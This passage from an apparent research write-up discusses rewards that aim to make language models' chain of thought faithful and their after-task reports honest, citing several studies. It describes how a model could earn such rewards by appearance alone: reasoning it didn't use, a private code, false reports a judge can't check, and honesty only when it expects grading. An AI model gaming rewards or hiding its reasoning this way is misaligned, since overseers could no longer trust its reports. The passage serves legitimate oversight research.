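None of the six trained models depended on the content of its reasoning more than the untrained one did. Results also varied a great deal between runs with the same reward. The second run with each reward, taken alone, would have looked like a large success, and the third like a failure.

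The untrained model's results show why the bonus missed its target. Cutting the model's reasoning in half changed 27.7 per cent of its decisions, but the filler changed 40.3 per cent, so a changed decision is not strong evidence that the model relied on what it had written. Without any reasoning, this model almost always decides to speak, including at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should stay silent. Any disruption to its reasoning pushes it back towards that habit and changes many decisions, whatever the missing text contained. The model could therefore earn the bonus by needing some reasoning in the usual place, even if it made little use of the content.

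Weak training may have contributed. In the original set-up, about 15 of every 16 groups contained only attempts that earned the same reward as each other, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. Mendi and Bent later reduced that to about 3 in 16 and trained for longer, but the model's decisions still didn't improve.

Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance also relies on cutting reasoning short, so it needs the same check with filler. Their case is stronger because rewarding causal importance also generally made the reasoning more useful to another reader, which a change of habit wouldn't explain. The information reward avoids this problem by comparing one complete piece of reasoning with others on the same question, so a model isn't rewarded just for writing some reasoning.

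### Paying for an honest report afterwards

A developer can also leave the chain of thought alone and ask for a separate report after the task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to report whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the report depended only on the report's honesty and did not affect the reward for the task. The model often admitted to failings that its main answer had hidden, and training made the reports modestly more honest.

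If the reward for an honest report is separate from the reward for the task, a model loses no reward by admitting a fault. For example, a model might get 1 for a program that recognises the tests and another 0.5 for reporting this honestly. If it admits it, it gets 1.5 in total. If it lies, it gets 1 when the judge notices and 1.5 when the judge doesn't, so it never earns more by lying. But if admitting it lost the model its task reward, the model would get 0.5 for being honest and 1.5 for a successful lie.

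To assess a report, the judge still has to know what happened. An agent's records show its actions but not its reasons, so reports on actions should be easier to train than reports on reasons. A model also may not know its own reasons well enough to report them. As with the chain of thought, discarding versions of the model that admit to faults would bring back some of the pressure to hide them.

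Another risk is that a model like Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint would write honest reports only when it predicted that someone would grade them.

### Which text, which judge

These rewards differ in the text they act on, in who judges it, and in whether a model can earn them by appearance alone.

| Reward | Text it acts on | Judge | How appearance could earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for steps | Written working | People, or a model that imitates them | Sound steps that the model didn't use |
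| Prover–verifier game | The solution a reader sees | A smaller model trained on misleading solutions | Sound steps that the model didn't use, or an error the verifier misses |
| Information about the output | Chain of thought | The model itself | Stating the answer early, or a private code |
| Bonus for decisions that change | Chain of thought | An automatic test that cuts the reasoning short | Any text in the usual place |
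| Honest report | A separate account | A judge of honesty | A false account that the judge can't check |

Anwar and colleagues checked whether models had earned the information reward by stating the answer early. They deleted copies of the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to the monitor, which did almost as well as before.

When training rewards only a finished solution or a separate report, the chain of thought remains available as independent evidence. Rewarding the chain of thought itself makes it less independent, because the model may have learned to write whatever scores well. A developer who does this needs another test that is not used in training.

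Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers to predict the model's decision from its internal activity, and never used the results as a reward. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.64 and 0.68 during the first three quarters of the untrained model's reasoning, hardly better than a prediction from the conversation alone (0.63). At the end of the reasoning they scored 0.98. This suggests that the model reached its decision while reasoning and wasn't just justifying an earlier one, though by the end the classifiers may partly have been detecting a decision the model had already stated. The pattern was much the same with and without the faithfulness bonus.
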